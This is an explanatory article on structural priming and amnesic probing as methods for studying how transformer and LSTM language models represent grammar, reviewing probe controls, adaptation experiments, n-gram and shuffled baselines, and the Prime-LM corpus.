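# Priming and amnesic probing: testing how linguistic representations in transformer language models relate to one another

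## Language models, their internal vectors, and what it means for two representations to be related

Priming and amnesic probing are two methods for studying how a language model organises grammatical information. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. To do this, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every word in the text. Since about 2015, researchers have used these vectors to identify grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, which verb it is the subject of, and whether it is in a subordinate clause. This work showed that the vectors encode a good deal of grammar, but not how the encodings of different properties relate to one another. For instance, it left open whether a model has one general encoding of the passive or a separate one for each verb, and whether erasing a word's part of speech would also erase its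 grammatical number.

Priming comes from psychology, where experimenters have used it on people since the 1980s. It measures how exposure to one sentence structure changes the probability of another. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), deletes a property such as part of speech from a model's vectors and measures how the model's predictions change.

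The evidence comes largely from a few small models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and found that BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of all results, or 58% with its variants. English is similarly dominant among the languages studied. The commercial chatbots of 2026 are much larger, and outsiders generally cannot access their vectors.

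### From a sentence to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a tokenizer may split off a common ending like *-ing*). It then looks up a fixed starting vector for each token in a table, so *love* gets the same vector from the table whether it is used as a noun or a verb.

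A stack of identically structured layers then revises these vectors. Each layer works in two steps. The attention step compares a token's vector with those of other tokens and mixes in information from them, using weights learned in training. The feed-forward step transforms each vector separately, expanding it and then shrinking it back to its original length. The output of one layer is the input of the next. By the middle of the stack, the vector for *love* depends on the words around it, so the noun and the verb have different vectors.

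A word's representation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for that word in context. BERT-base, the version most studies use, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. If each word in the seven-word sentence *The skater the officers love is happy* is a single token, BERT-base computes 84 representations for the sentence, or about 64,500 unlabeled numbers.

### Masked and left-to-right models

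Transformers differ in which neighbouring words the attention step can use. BERT is a masked model, trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a left-to-right model. It predicts each word from the words before it, and a token's representation depends only on that token and the tokens to its left. The representation of *skater* in GPT-2 is therefore the same whatever follows, while in BERT it can reflect the later clause about the officers.

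The difference decides what an experimenter can measure. A left-to-right model gives a probability to a whole sentence, because one can multiply the probabilities of its words in order, or equivalently add their logarithms:

$$\log P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) score their sentences this way in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*. Masked models don't allow this breakdown, because each prediction may already use the words to the right. With BERT, experimenters usually hide one word and look at the probability the model gives each candidate for that position. This is partly why priming studies favour left-to-right models while much of the work on removal uses BERT.

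Both kinds of experiment often report surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, write it for a word $x$ after a context $C$ as

$$S(x \mid C) = -\log_2 P(x \mid C).$$

Surprisal falls as probability rises. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. For example, the sentences Sinclair and colleagues built had a mean probability of around $10^{-18}$, or roughly 60 bits.

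### The grammar in the experiments

The experiments use a few grammatical notions. Some are properties, which are labels an individual word can have. Others are structures, which are patterns of a whole sentence that stay the same when the words change.

One of Kulmizev and Nivre's examples, *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, illustrates three linguistic properties. The part of speech of *keys* is noun. Its dependency label, which names its grammatical relation to another word, is subject, because it is the subject of *are*. The sentence also shows subject-verb agreement, since the verb is plural because *keys* is plural. The noun nearest the verb, *cabinet*, is an attractor, meaning a noun that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that relied on the nearest noun would give *is* a higher probability than *are*, because *cabinet* is singular.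 Researchers therefore compare the two probabilities after *The keys to the cabinet* to test whether the model's predictions follow the sentence's grammatical structure.

A relative clause modifies a noun, as *that the employee welcomed* modifies *conspiracy* in *The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country*. The conspiracy is both what divided the country and what the employee welcomed, but there is a gap after *welcomed* where the object would normally stand. Speakers can drop *that* here, which gives a reduced relative clause.

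The remaining two are alternations, pairs of structures that express the same content. The dative alternation pairs the double-object form, *The boss gave the dog a bone*, with the prepositional form, *The boss gave a bone to the dog*. The active/passive alternation pairs *The actor followed the student* with *The student was followed by the actor*. Alternations are convenient because the experimenter can change the structure while keeping the meaning and vocabulary almost the same.

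### Probes, directions and subspaces

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a representation. The researcher collects representations of words whose labels are known, trains the probe on some of them without changing the language model, and tests it on the rest.

Each representation $h$ can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A linear probe for a two-way property, such as singular versus plural, consists of a vector $w$ and a threshold. It computes the score $w \cdot h$ and predicts "plural" if the score is above the threshold. The score measures how far the point lies along the direction of $w$. The threshold sets a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$, with singular words mostly on one side and plural words mostly on the other.

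Projection splits a point into a part along a given direction and a part perpendicular to it. For example, let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, an arrow of length 1, and let $h = (2, 1)$. The score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The part of $h$ along the arrow is 2 times $w$, or $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the remainder is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a score of zero. Replacing every point with its remainder would therefore make this probe give the same answer for all of them.

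Many properties need more than one direction. A probe for 12 parts of speech computes 12 scores and picks the highest. Only the differences between scores matter, which leaves at most 11 independent directions. Together such directions span a subspace, as two arrows on a tabletop span the tabletop. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, define the subspace of a property in just this way for two models of the open Pythia family. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the split reads

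$$h = UU^{\top}h + (I - UU^{\top})h,$$

with the part inside the subspace first and the remainder second. Even a yes-or-no property can occupy several directions, because a model may encode it redundantly. For the property of being inside a relative clause, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, worked with eight.

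### What a successful probe leaves open

If a probe recovers part of speech with 97% accuracy, that does not by itself show that the model uses part of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the probe is trained separately from the model, and that nothing connects it to the computations by which the model makes its own predictions. The high accuracy may come largely from the probe, or from some other property that correlates with part of speech. Even if the model does represent part of speech, later layers may not use it.

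Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much the probe contributes. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The representations came from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT that is not a transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer, which can memorise more, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's score on real parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it nearly matches the first's.

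Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. (Researchers who edit representations use the same word for the degree to which an edit leaves other information unchanged.) Comparing selectivity can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. ELMo's first layer beat its second on part-of-speech accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points to 26.0. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that a probe can recognise individual words more easily there.

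*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task as trivial and unlike language, because random tagging always gives a word the same tag, while an English word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. The paper proposes a different control, and according to Belinkov, later work found the two almost equivalent in theory and in practice. Wang and colleagues still use the original in 2026.

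A control for memorisation does not account for correlated properties. Most words occur almost always as one part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe may in effect be identifying words. To check this, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the procedure and predicted BERT-base's representations from two sets of features, one describing the word itself and one its syntactic role. Leaving out either set made the fit worse, and leaving out the word features made it worse by more. Syntax in BERT-base is therefore more than a by-product of word identity, at least with these feature sets. They acknowledge that their method cannot show whether BERT uses this syntactic information.

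*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe can recover a property that a model does not need for its task. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set of models trained only on sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A comparison set trained on the same number of sentences, but with mixed tenses. In a typical pair of models, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the model trained only on the past tense and 82.9% from the model trained on mixed tenses, where guessing gives 50%. The results for subject number and object number were similar.

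Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense dropped to the low sixties, but whether the task involved tense still made little difference. In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter at random in the training strings, and a probe could also detect that letter well above chance. Smaller models retained less information about the letter.

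These models were neither transformers nor language models, which limits how far the result generalizes. Predicting words is a much broader task than judging inferences. It is hard to name a grammatical property that would never help with it, so it would be difficult to build a training text in which tense is useless. A transformer could still encode a property that is readable but unused, and there is evidence of this in recent models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. Linear methods could read this relation in all four. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions encoding it also had a fair degree of control over the predicted words, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little.

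### Three relations in one sentence

Researchers can mean quite different things when they say that a model "relates" two pieces of grammar. The sentence *The skater the officers love is happy*, adapted from Ravfogel and colleagues, can illustrate all of them. The main verb *is* agrees with *skater*. Inside the reduced relative clause, *love* agrees with *officers*, which is also an attractor for *is*.

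One claim is that the model represents two structures similarly. If the model has some general encoding of relative clauses, its representation of the original sentence should be closer to that of *The skater that the officers love is happy*, which has an unreduced relative clause, than to that of *The officers love the skater and are happy*, which has much the same words but no relative clause. The similarity should also hold when the vocabulary is completely different. Similarity is a matter of degree, and it can have superficial causes. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) warn in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* that two sentences may resemble each other because they have the same number of words or of determiners such as *the*.

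A different claim concerns two properties of a single word. *Love* is plural here, and it is also inside a relative clause. Each property has its own subspace. Projecting out clause membership leaves number readable if the two subspaces are perpendicular, but makes number harder to read if they share directions. The overlap may belong to the model, or it may come from the researcher's examples. If most of the words inside relative clauses were plural, a probe for clause membership would also pick up number. To avoid this, Ravfogel and colleagues put all the verbs in their training sentences in the past tense, where a verb like *loved* has the same form in the singular and the plural.

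One representation can depend on another even if their subspaces are perpendicular. For example, to work out that *skater* is the subject of *is*, a model may first have to establish where the relative clause ends. An early layer could compute that boundary, and a later layer could use it to find the subject.

To test the last claim, which is about behaviour, an experimenter can hide *is*, have BERT predict the missing verb, and alter the representation at that position so that it wrongly encodes the verb as inside the relative clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, it should then shift probability from *is* to *are*, because a verb inside the clause would agree with *officers*. If the alteration changed the encoding but the probabilities stay the same, BERT is not using that information at that layer to choose the verb, even if a probe can read it accurately.

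None of these claims implies the others. Two properties can share directions that no later layer uses. A model can use a property to choose a verb even if that property's subspace doesn't overlap with any other subspace of interest. A model might also represent reduced and unreduced relative clauses alike without using the clause boundary to get agreement right.

Priming tests whether a model represents two structures alike. Removing a property from the model's vectors tests whether that property affects the model's behaviour. The experimenter can then probe for a second property to test whether the encodings of the two overlap.

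## Priming as a test of whether two structures are represented alike

Speakers tend to reuse sentence structures they have recently heard or produced. Psychologists call this structural priming and use it to study how the mind represents grammar. Language model researchers have adopted the method and the argument behind it, so objections to using priming on humans often apply to using it on models too.

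### Structural priming in people

Kathryn Bock published the first controlled study in 1986. Her participants repeated a sentence aloud, the prime, and then described an unrelated picture in their own words. They were more likely to describe the picture with a passive, such as *The church is being struck by lightning*, after repeating a passive, such as *The referee was punched by one of the fans*, than after repeating the active version. Bock found the same effect for datives. *The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming* reports that participants produced 23% more prepositional than double-object descriptions after a prepositional prime, and 22% more double-object than prepositional descriptions after a double-object prime.

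The participants do not know that the experiment is about structure. In the procedure described in *The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000), the experimenter hides this by scattering the primes and pictures through a long list of unrelated sentences and pictures and presenting the task as a memory test. Participants say whether each item has come up before. They also repeat the sentences and describe the pictures, supposedly to help them remember.

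A passive prime and a passive description both contain a form of *be* and usually *by*, so the shared words could explain the priming without any shared structure. Later experiments tested this and other simple explanations, and *An experimental approach to linguistic representation* (Branigan and Pickering, 2017) reviews them. Priming does not require a repeated preposition. *The secretary baked the cake for her boss* led to more descriptions like *The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man*, although the prime has *for* and the description has *to*. Rhythm does not explain the effect either. *Susan brought a book to Stella* primed prepositional datives, but *Susan brought a book to study*, which has the same rhythm and a different structure, did not. Dutch speakers even repeated the order of *was* and *blocked* in clauses where both orders are grammatical and mean the same.

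In *Thirty years of structural priming*, Dell and Ferreira (2016) recall a famous psychologist who refused to believe Bock's results because they would have forced the field to accept that syntax can be isolated from meaning. They write that disbelief was no longer an option thirty years later, because so many experiments had found priming in speech production, with effects that were not small. Researchers now disagreed about what causes priming.

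### From priming to shared representation

Branigan and Pickering argue that priming should replace acceptability judgments as the main evidence about how people represent grammar. A judgment that a sentence is acceptable shows that it belongs to the language, but not how its parts fit together. Priming is the effect of processing one sentence on the later processing of another. If sentence B primes A more than C does, they reason, then A's representation is more similar to B's than to C's.

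In structural priming, exposure to a sentence X makes a later sentence Y more likely than exposure to an alternative sentence would. If X and Y share no content words, and X differs from the alternative only in structure, then whatever carries over from X to Y must be structural, and the mind must use it to represent both sentences. Critics have challenged every part of this argument.

Priming between sentences with different verbs is well established for speaking but less so for reading. Chang (2025), in *Syntactic Priming*, reports that reading-time experiments do not always find it. This matters for language models because measuring the probability a model gives to a ready-made sentence is more like measuring a reader's response than asking a speaker to describe a picture. Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, write that priming effects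 are more confusing and diverse than Branigan and Pickering's theory suggests.

It is also hard to find two sentences that share only their structure. A prepositional dative names the object before the recipient, and usually a thing before a person, so a speaker who repeats the form might be repeating either of those orders. Branigan and Pickering accept this but argue that a series of experiments can rule out the alternatives one at a time, as with *to* and *for*. But Dell and Ferreira cite two studies in which the order of roles in an event had a priming effect independent of syntax. According to *Existential priming in L2 Chinese*, priming is rarely purely syntactic, because repeated words, similar events and the reuse of earlier discourse can all produce what looks like syntactic priming or strengthen it. Lester, Du Bois and colleagues (2017) agree that priming is better evidence than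 acceptability judgments, but dispute the conclusion that syntax works independently of vocabulary.

The last step, inferring a representation from an effect on behaviour, drew the most objections. Branigan and Pickering had criticised acceptability judgments for "source ambiguity", because a speaker may reject a sentence for being ungrammatical, rare or hard to process, and researchers cannot tell which from the judgment alone. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, reply that priming has the same problem. They argue that it draws on implicit memory, which may differ from what people use when producing or understanding a sentence. Meyer (2017), in *Structural priming is not a Royal Road to representations*, also doubts that priming gives direct evidence about stored representations, and Hagoort (2017), in *Don't forget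 neurobiology*, wants brain measurements alongside behavioural ones.

Branigan and Pickering anticipated one version of this worry, that a confusing sentence might be easier to read after another confusing sentence simply because the reader is now prepared for unusual analyses. They answer that this effect would extend to confusing sentences of every kind, so an experimenter could distinguish it from structural priming. This seems right, but it means that a priming effect between two structures shows little until someone has tested a third, unrelated structure.

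### Residual activation and implicit learning

One of the two main theories of how priming works in people is residual activation. In *The Representation of Verbs* (1998), Pickering and Branigan found priming between sentences with different verbs, and stronger priming when the verb was the same. Changing the verb's tense, aspect or number made no difference. They proposed that the mind has an entry for each verb, linked to nodes for the structures the verb can take. *Give* and *show* are both linked to one node for the double-object form and another for the prepositional form. Using a structure activates its node, and some activation remains for a while, which makes the structure easier to choose again. The link between the verb and the node also stays active, which would explain why repeating the verb strengthens priming, an effect known as the lexical boost.

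Leftover activation should fade within seconds, or as soon as the speaker moves on to other sentences. Bock and Griffin tested this by putting unrelated items between the prime and the picture. They used zero, one or two items in one experiment and zero, four or ten in the other. Priming persisted even across ten items, so they concluded that it is a form of implicit learning, in which producing a sentence slightly changes the procedures for producing the next one.

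Chang and two colleagues later built this idea into a neural network that learned grammar by predicting words and adjusting itself after each error. They left learning on while the network processed the prime. The network changes most when its predictions are most wrong, so rare structures should prime more strongly than common ones. Human experiments have often found this. Dell and Ferreira describe one in which passive primes strongly influenced the structures speakers chose, while active primes did not. People with amnesia also show priming, even when their explicit memory for the prime sentence is impaired.

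Experiments gave conflicting evidence about how long priming lasts. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2000) noted in *Syntactic priming in spoken production* that in an earlier written experiment, priming had disappeared after a single intervening sentence. When they had people complete sentences aloud instead, priming was about equally strong with and without an intervening sentence. Chang's summary draws on both theories, attributing the lasting priming between different verbs to implicit learning and the short-lived lexical boost to residual activation in explicit memory.

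Language models can be primed in ways that correspond to both theories. An experimenter can put the prime before the target in the text without changing the model's weights, which resembles residual activation, or train the model a little further on the prime, which resembles implicit learning. The earliest priming studies of neural language models used further training.

### Priming a network by training it further

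van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, introduced the method. Their model was an LSTM, short for long short-term memory, a kind of network that was standard before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a vector of fixed length as it goes. It has no attention step for looking back at earlier words, so anything it retains about them has to be in that running state. This one had learned from 90 million words of English Wikipedia. After each new sentence, van Schijndel and Linzen adjusted its weights by one training step and used the adjusted model on the next sentence.

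A little calculus shows what such a step can reveal. Write $L_X(\theta)$ for the surprisal of sentence X when the model has weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training on X changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_X(\theta),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L_X$ lists how strongly each weight affects the surprisal of X. If the step is small, the surprisal of another sentence Y then falls by approximately

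$$L_Y(\theta) - L_Y(\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla L_X(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_Y(\theta).$$

The fall is large when the same weight changes would make both sentences more probable. Priming by training therefore compares sentences by the weights they depend on, and only indirectly by the vectors the model computes for them. Some of those weights are tied to individual words, so two sentences that both contain *that* will tend to prime each other a little even if they share no structure.

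On a set of stories, adaptation reduced the model's perplexity from 141.49 to 86.99. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits, so a perplexity of 87 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 87 equally likely words. The adapted model's surprisal also predicted human reading times better than the original model's did. But a story repeats its names and vocabulary as well as its structures, so van Schijndel and Linzen ran two further tests to isolate the effect of syntax.

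The better controlled experiment used sentences like *The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid*. Readers tend to take *warned* as the main verb until they reach *conducted*, which shows that *warned about the dangers* is a reduced relative clause. Adding *who were* before *warned* removes the ambiguity. Van Schijndel and Linzen compared the surprisal of *conducted the midnight* in the two versions. The difference shrank as the model processed more of these sentences, while surprisal in the unambiguous version did not change significantly. Familiarity with the three words can't explain the smaller difference, because they are the same in both versions. The pattern of change resembled one from an experiment on people, although van Schijndel and Linzen mention that another group had questioned how robust a related human result was.

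The other test used datives. They mixed 100 double-object sentences into 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, adapted the model to the mixture, and then froze it. One set of test sentences expressed the same content as the double-object sentences in the prepositional form, so it shared their vocabulary but not their structure. The other set contained new double-object sentences that shared no content words with the originals. At the best learning rate, perplexity fell by 94% on the set with shared vocabulary and by 84% on the set with shared structure. At a learning rate ten times higher, the benefit from shared structure shrank more than the benefit from shared vocabulary.

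The 84% probably overstates the effect of structure. Van Schijndel and Linzen did not test prepositional sentences with new words, which would have shared neither vocabulary nor structure with the adaptation set. The model had been trained on encyclopedia articles, so it may have adapted partly to short, simple sentences about people throwing things to dogs.

### Measuring similarity between seven structures

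Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen used adaptation to measure how similarly a model represents different structures. If adapting the model to one structure lowers the surprisal of a second structure more than that of a third, they infer that the model represents the first structure more like the second than like the third. They compared five kinds of relative clause and two kinds of coordination, where *and* joins two verb phrases.

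| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unreduced object relative | *The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country.* |
| Reduced object relative | *The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country.* |
| Unreduced passive relative | *The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country.* |
| Reduced passive relative | *The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country.* |
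| Active subject relative | *The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings.* |
| Coordination matched to object and passive relatives | *The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country.* |
| Coordination matched to subject relatives | *The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings.* |

All the relative clauses contain a gap, in either subject or object position. The coordinated sentences have nearly the same words and no gap.

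Prasad and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, using 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 24 adverbs and 78 adjectives. For each structure, they made five pairs of lists, each with one list of 20 sentences for adaptation and one of 50 for testing. The two lists in a pair shared only function words, such as *the* and *by*, and a few intensifiers, such as *very*. To make the models less likely to adapt to superficial resemblances such as sentence length, they made 40% of the nouns plural, gave half the noun phrases an adjective, and added adverbs in varying positions.

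The experiment used 75 LSTMs in five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units per layer, trained on 2, 10 or 20 million words of Wikipedia. Five models were trained for each combination of size and amount of text, each on a different portion of Wikipedia.

The raw measurement is the fall in average surprisal on sentences with structure Y after adaptation to structure X:

$$A(Y \mid X) = \text{Surp}_{\text{before}}(Y) - \text{Surp}_{\text{after}}(Y).$$

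Raw falls are misleading, because they were larger for structures that were more surprising to begin with. This fits the gradient formula, since a model usually has larger gradients for sentences it predicts badly. Prasad and colleagues therefore fitted a regression line that predicts the fall from the initial surprisal, measured as a distance from the average, and subtracted the part due to initial surprisal:

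$$A(Y \mid X) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{Surp}(Y) + \epsilon$$

$$AE(Y \mid X) = A(Y \mid X) - \beta_1 \, \text{Surp}(Y)$$

The result, $AE$, is the adaptation effect. In their data the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.061, so if a structure's surprisal started one unit higher, it would typically fall by an extra 0.061.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the average initial surprisal is 8.0 and the slope is 0.1. After a model adapts to reduced object relatives, the surprisal of unreduced object relatives falls by 0.9, from 9.0 to 8.1, and that of coordinated sentences falls by 0.6, from 7.0 to 6.4. The unreduced relatives started 1.0 above the average, so their adaptation effect is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.8$. The coordinated sentences started 1.0 below it, so theirs is $0.6 - 0.1 \times (-1.0) = 0.7$. The advantage for relative clauses shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, so two thirds of it came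 from their higher starting point.

Adaptation effects are still not comparable between models. A model that has seen more text changes less after 20 sentences, which lowers all its effects. For comparisons between models, Prasad and colleagues divided the effect on sentences in the same class as the adaptation sentences by the effect on sentences outside it:

$$D = \frac{AE(\text{same class} \mid X)}{AE(\text{other class} \mid X)}$$

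A ratio above 1 means that the class holds together. In the invented example it is $0.8 / 0.7$, or about 1.14.

### What the LSTMs grouped together

For all seven structures, adaptation helped most with new sentences of the same structure. The advantage over other structures ranged from about 0.20 units of surprisal for reduced passive relatives to about 0.51 for unreduced object relatives.

The four object and passive types also formed subgroups. The adaptation effect was about 0.09 higher when the adaptation and test structures matched only in reduction, and 0.14 higher when they matched only in passivity, than when they differed in both. For these models, *the conspiracy the employee welcomed* was therefore closer to *the conspiracy that the employee welcomed* than to *the conspiracy welcomed by the employee*. A linguist would group the phrases the same way, but counting word edits would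 also give this grouping, because the first two phrases differ by one word.

At the most general level, models adapted to one kind of relative clause improved more on other kinds of relative clause than on coordination. This grouping is the most interesting because no function word occurs in all five types, which share only a silent gap. The effect was weak, with an advantage of about 0.08, roughly the same as for a match in reduction alone. The two kinds of coordination, which share the word *and*, had an advantage of about 0.35 over relative clauses.

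Prasad and colleagues then checked how much of the grouping came from function words. They adapted untrained models to the same 20 sentences and computed the same ratios. These models had been exposed to no other English, so only words in the adaptation sentences could produce a grouping. All the classes still had ratios above 1. The trained models had higher ratios than the untrained ones for relative clauses of the same type and for relative clauses that matched in reduction, so training contributed to those groupings. For relative clauses as a whole, training made no difference. The word *and* appeared in all the coordinated sentences and none of the relative clauses, which may have been enough to separate them. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that LSTMs represent the gap. Ravfogel and colleagues later looked for a shared representation of relative clauses in BERT by altering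 its vectors directly.

More training text made the ratios smaller, and Prasad and colleagues infer that the ability to track abstract properties declines as the training set grows. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a small drop, about 0.02 per standard deviation of corpus size for relative clauses of the same type. Twenty million words is also very little text compared with the more than three billion that BERT trained on.

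They also tested whether the similarity mattered for the models' predictions. LSTMs are poor at agreement across an object relative, as in *The farmer that the parents love swims*. Such clauses are rare, so a model that treats them like other relative clauses might learn agreement from more common kinds and do better. But a model's similarity ratio did not predict its accuracy, either for unreduced object relatives (p = 0.95) or for reduced ones (p = 0.47), although larger models were more accurate. The similarity may have been too slight to help, or the models may not use it to choose a verb, and priming alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

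### Word order and vocabulary as rival explanations

A year later, Kodner and Gupta (2020) repeated this study in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, adding two baselines designed to have no access to syntax. They argued that if these baselines produced the same results, the results could not be evidence that LSTMs represent syntax.

One baseline was an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from counts of short word sequences, here at most four words long. It has no representation of clauses or gaps. Kodner and Gupta trained 20 such models and adapted them to Prasad and colleagues' sentences. For six of the seven structures, the models improved more on the structure they had adapted to than on the others. They also reproduced the ordering by passivity and reduction, with an average effect of 0.610 when both matched, 0.594 when only passivity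 matched, 0.575 when only reduction matched and 0.572 when neither did. Short word sequences are therefore enough to produce the pattern, although the differences are much smaller than the LSTMs'.

The other baseline used the original kind of LSTM, trained on normal text. Kodner and Gupta shuffled the words of each adaptation sentence, so the models could adapt only to words and not to syntax, and then tested the models on the normal test sentences. For six of the seven structures, the models again improved more on sentences with the structure that the adaptation sentences had before shuffling. The effects were smaller than with intact adaptation sentences, but roughly ten times as large as the n-gram models'.

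The words alone could produce this effect in two ways. First, a shuffled passive relative still contains *was* and *by*. Second, Prasad and colleagues required their sentences to be plausible, so the nouns and verbs that fit one template may also be used in similar ways elsewhere. A model that had learned those similarities could carry the adaptation over to new words. The untrained models in the original study could not reveal this second effect, because they had not learned how words are used.

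Neither baseline reproduced every result. In the comparison of relative clauses and coordination, the n-gram models showed the expected advantage when adapted to coordination but not when adapted to relative clauses. The shuffled LSTMs showed the reverse. Kodner and Gupta take this as support for their explanation that word order and lexical similarity each account for part of the pattern, and that an LSTM with intact sentences has access to both. A defender of the original study could reply that nobody has shown that the two add up to the full effect, and that intact sentences produced larger effects than either baseline.

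Kodner and Gupta's criticism of the standard of proof is harder to answer. Prasad and colleagues counted any significant difference in the right direction as a success, without setting a minimum size. The n-gram models would mostly have passed by that standard. A similarity measure of this kind has to outperform a baseline. Kodner and Gupta suggest using grammatical nonsense, in the style of *colorless green ideas*, to weaken the cues from vocabulary. They also propose abandoning templates and testing models on practical tasks, such as question answering, with sentences that require syntax to understand.

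Later in 2020, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel applied the method to a wider range of sentences with gaps in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*. They found evidence that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, have a general representation of the fact that a sentence contains a gap and a phrase that fills it. They found no evidence that the networks had learned any of the grammatical constraints that these constructions share. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on the first finding in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*. They controlled what a model saw in training and concluded that it relied on superficial properties of the input rather than on a shared generalisation.

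All the priming results so far come from LSTMs or other recurrent networks, apart from the n-gram baseline. They may not hold for transformers, which can directly access every earlier word. Nobody appears to have published the same adaptation effect for a transformer. Sinclair and colleagues studied priming in transformers but avoided the regression because it assumes that the fall in surprisal increases linearly with initial surprisal and that the scatter around the line is even, and neither was true of their data. Instead, they compared the effects of two primes on the same target sentence, so that initial surprisal cancels out. They point out that this comparison would also work with two further-trained copies of a model, but in their experiments they put the prime in the context and left the weights unchanged.

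## Priming by context in transformers

An experimenter primes a transformer through its context by giving it two sentences in a row and measuring the probability it assigns to the second. The weights stay fixed, so the first sentence can affect this probability only through the vectors the model computes for that first sentence. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) points out that this method tests, without requiring access to the vectors, whether grammatical representations affect a model's output.

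Sinclair and colleagues used the method on eleven left-to-right transformers. Five were versions of GPT-2, and three were versions of DialoGPT, which is GPT-2 trained further on dialogue. The other three belonged to GPT-Neo, an open family modelled on GPT-3. The largest GPT-Neo model they used has 2.7 billion weights.

### Two primes for one target

Let $T_X$ be a target sentence with structure X, $P_X$ a prime with the same structure, and $P_Y$ a prime with the same content in the alternative structure. The priming effect is

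$$PE(T_X) = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y).$$

A positive value means that the target was more probable after the matching prime than after the alternative. For example, suppose the target *The professor sent the tea to the band* has a log probability of −41.2 after *A pilot bought a pie for an attorney* and −41.9 after *A pilot bought an attorney a pie*. (The sentences come from the study, but the numbers are invented.) The priming effect is $-41.2 - (-41.9) = 0.7$. With natural logarithms, this means the target is about twice as probable after the matching prime ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$).

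Because the target is the same in both terms, its initial surprisal cancels out, so the formula needs no correction like the one in Prasad and colleagues' adaptation effect. The two primes also have the same nouns and verb, so their topic can't contribute much to the difference between the terms. Only some function words differ, since a prepositional dative adds *to* or *for* and a passive adds *by* and a form of *be*.

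A single prime may happen to suit its target, so Sinclair and colleagues paired each target with ten primes and averaged the results. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so an effect of 0.7 could come almost entirely from one word. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) later measured the effect word by word in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*

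### The Prime-LM corpus

The sentences come from Prime-LM, a corpus of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs that Sinclair and colleagues generated from templates. They used 119 nouns, 48 verbs for the active/passive alternation and 16 verbs for the dative, all common English words. They labelled the kinds of noun each verb can take so that the sentences would make sense. Three native speakers checked a sample.

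The core set has 15,000 pairs for each target structure, made from 1,500 targets with ten primes each. Prime and target share no nouns or verbs. They also contain no words that people associate with each other, according to a database of the first related word people think of when given a word. If the prime uses *a*, the target uses *the*, and if a prepositional prime has *for*, its target has *to*, so dative primes and targets have no words in common. Passive primes and targets share *by*, which every passive needs, but one uses *is* and the other uses *was*.

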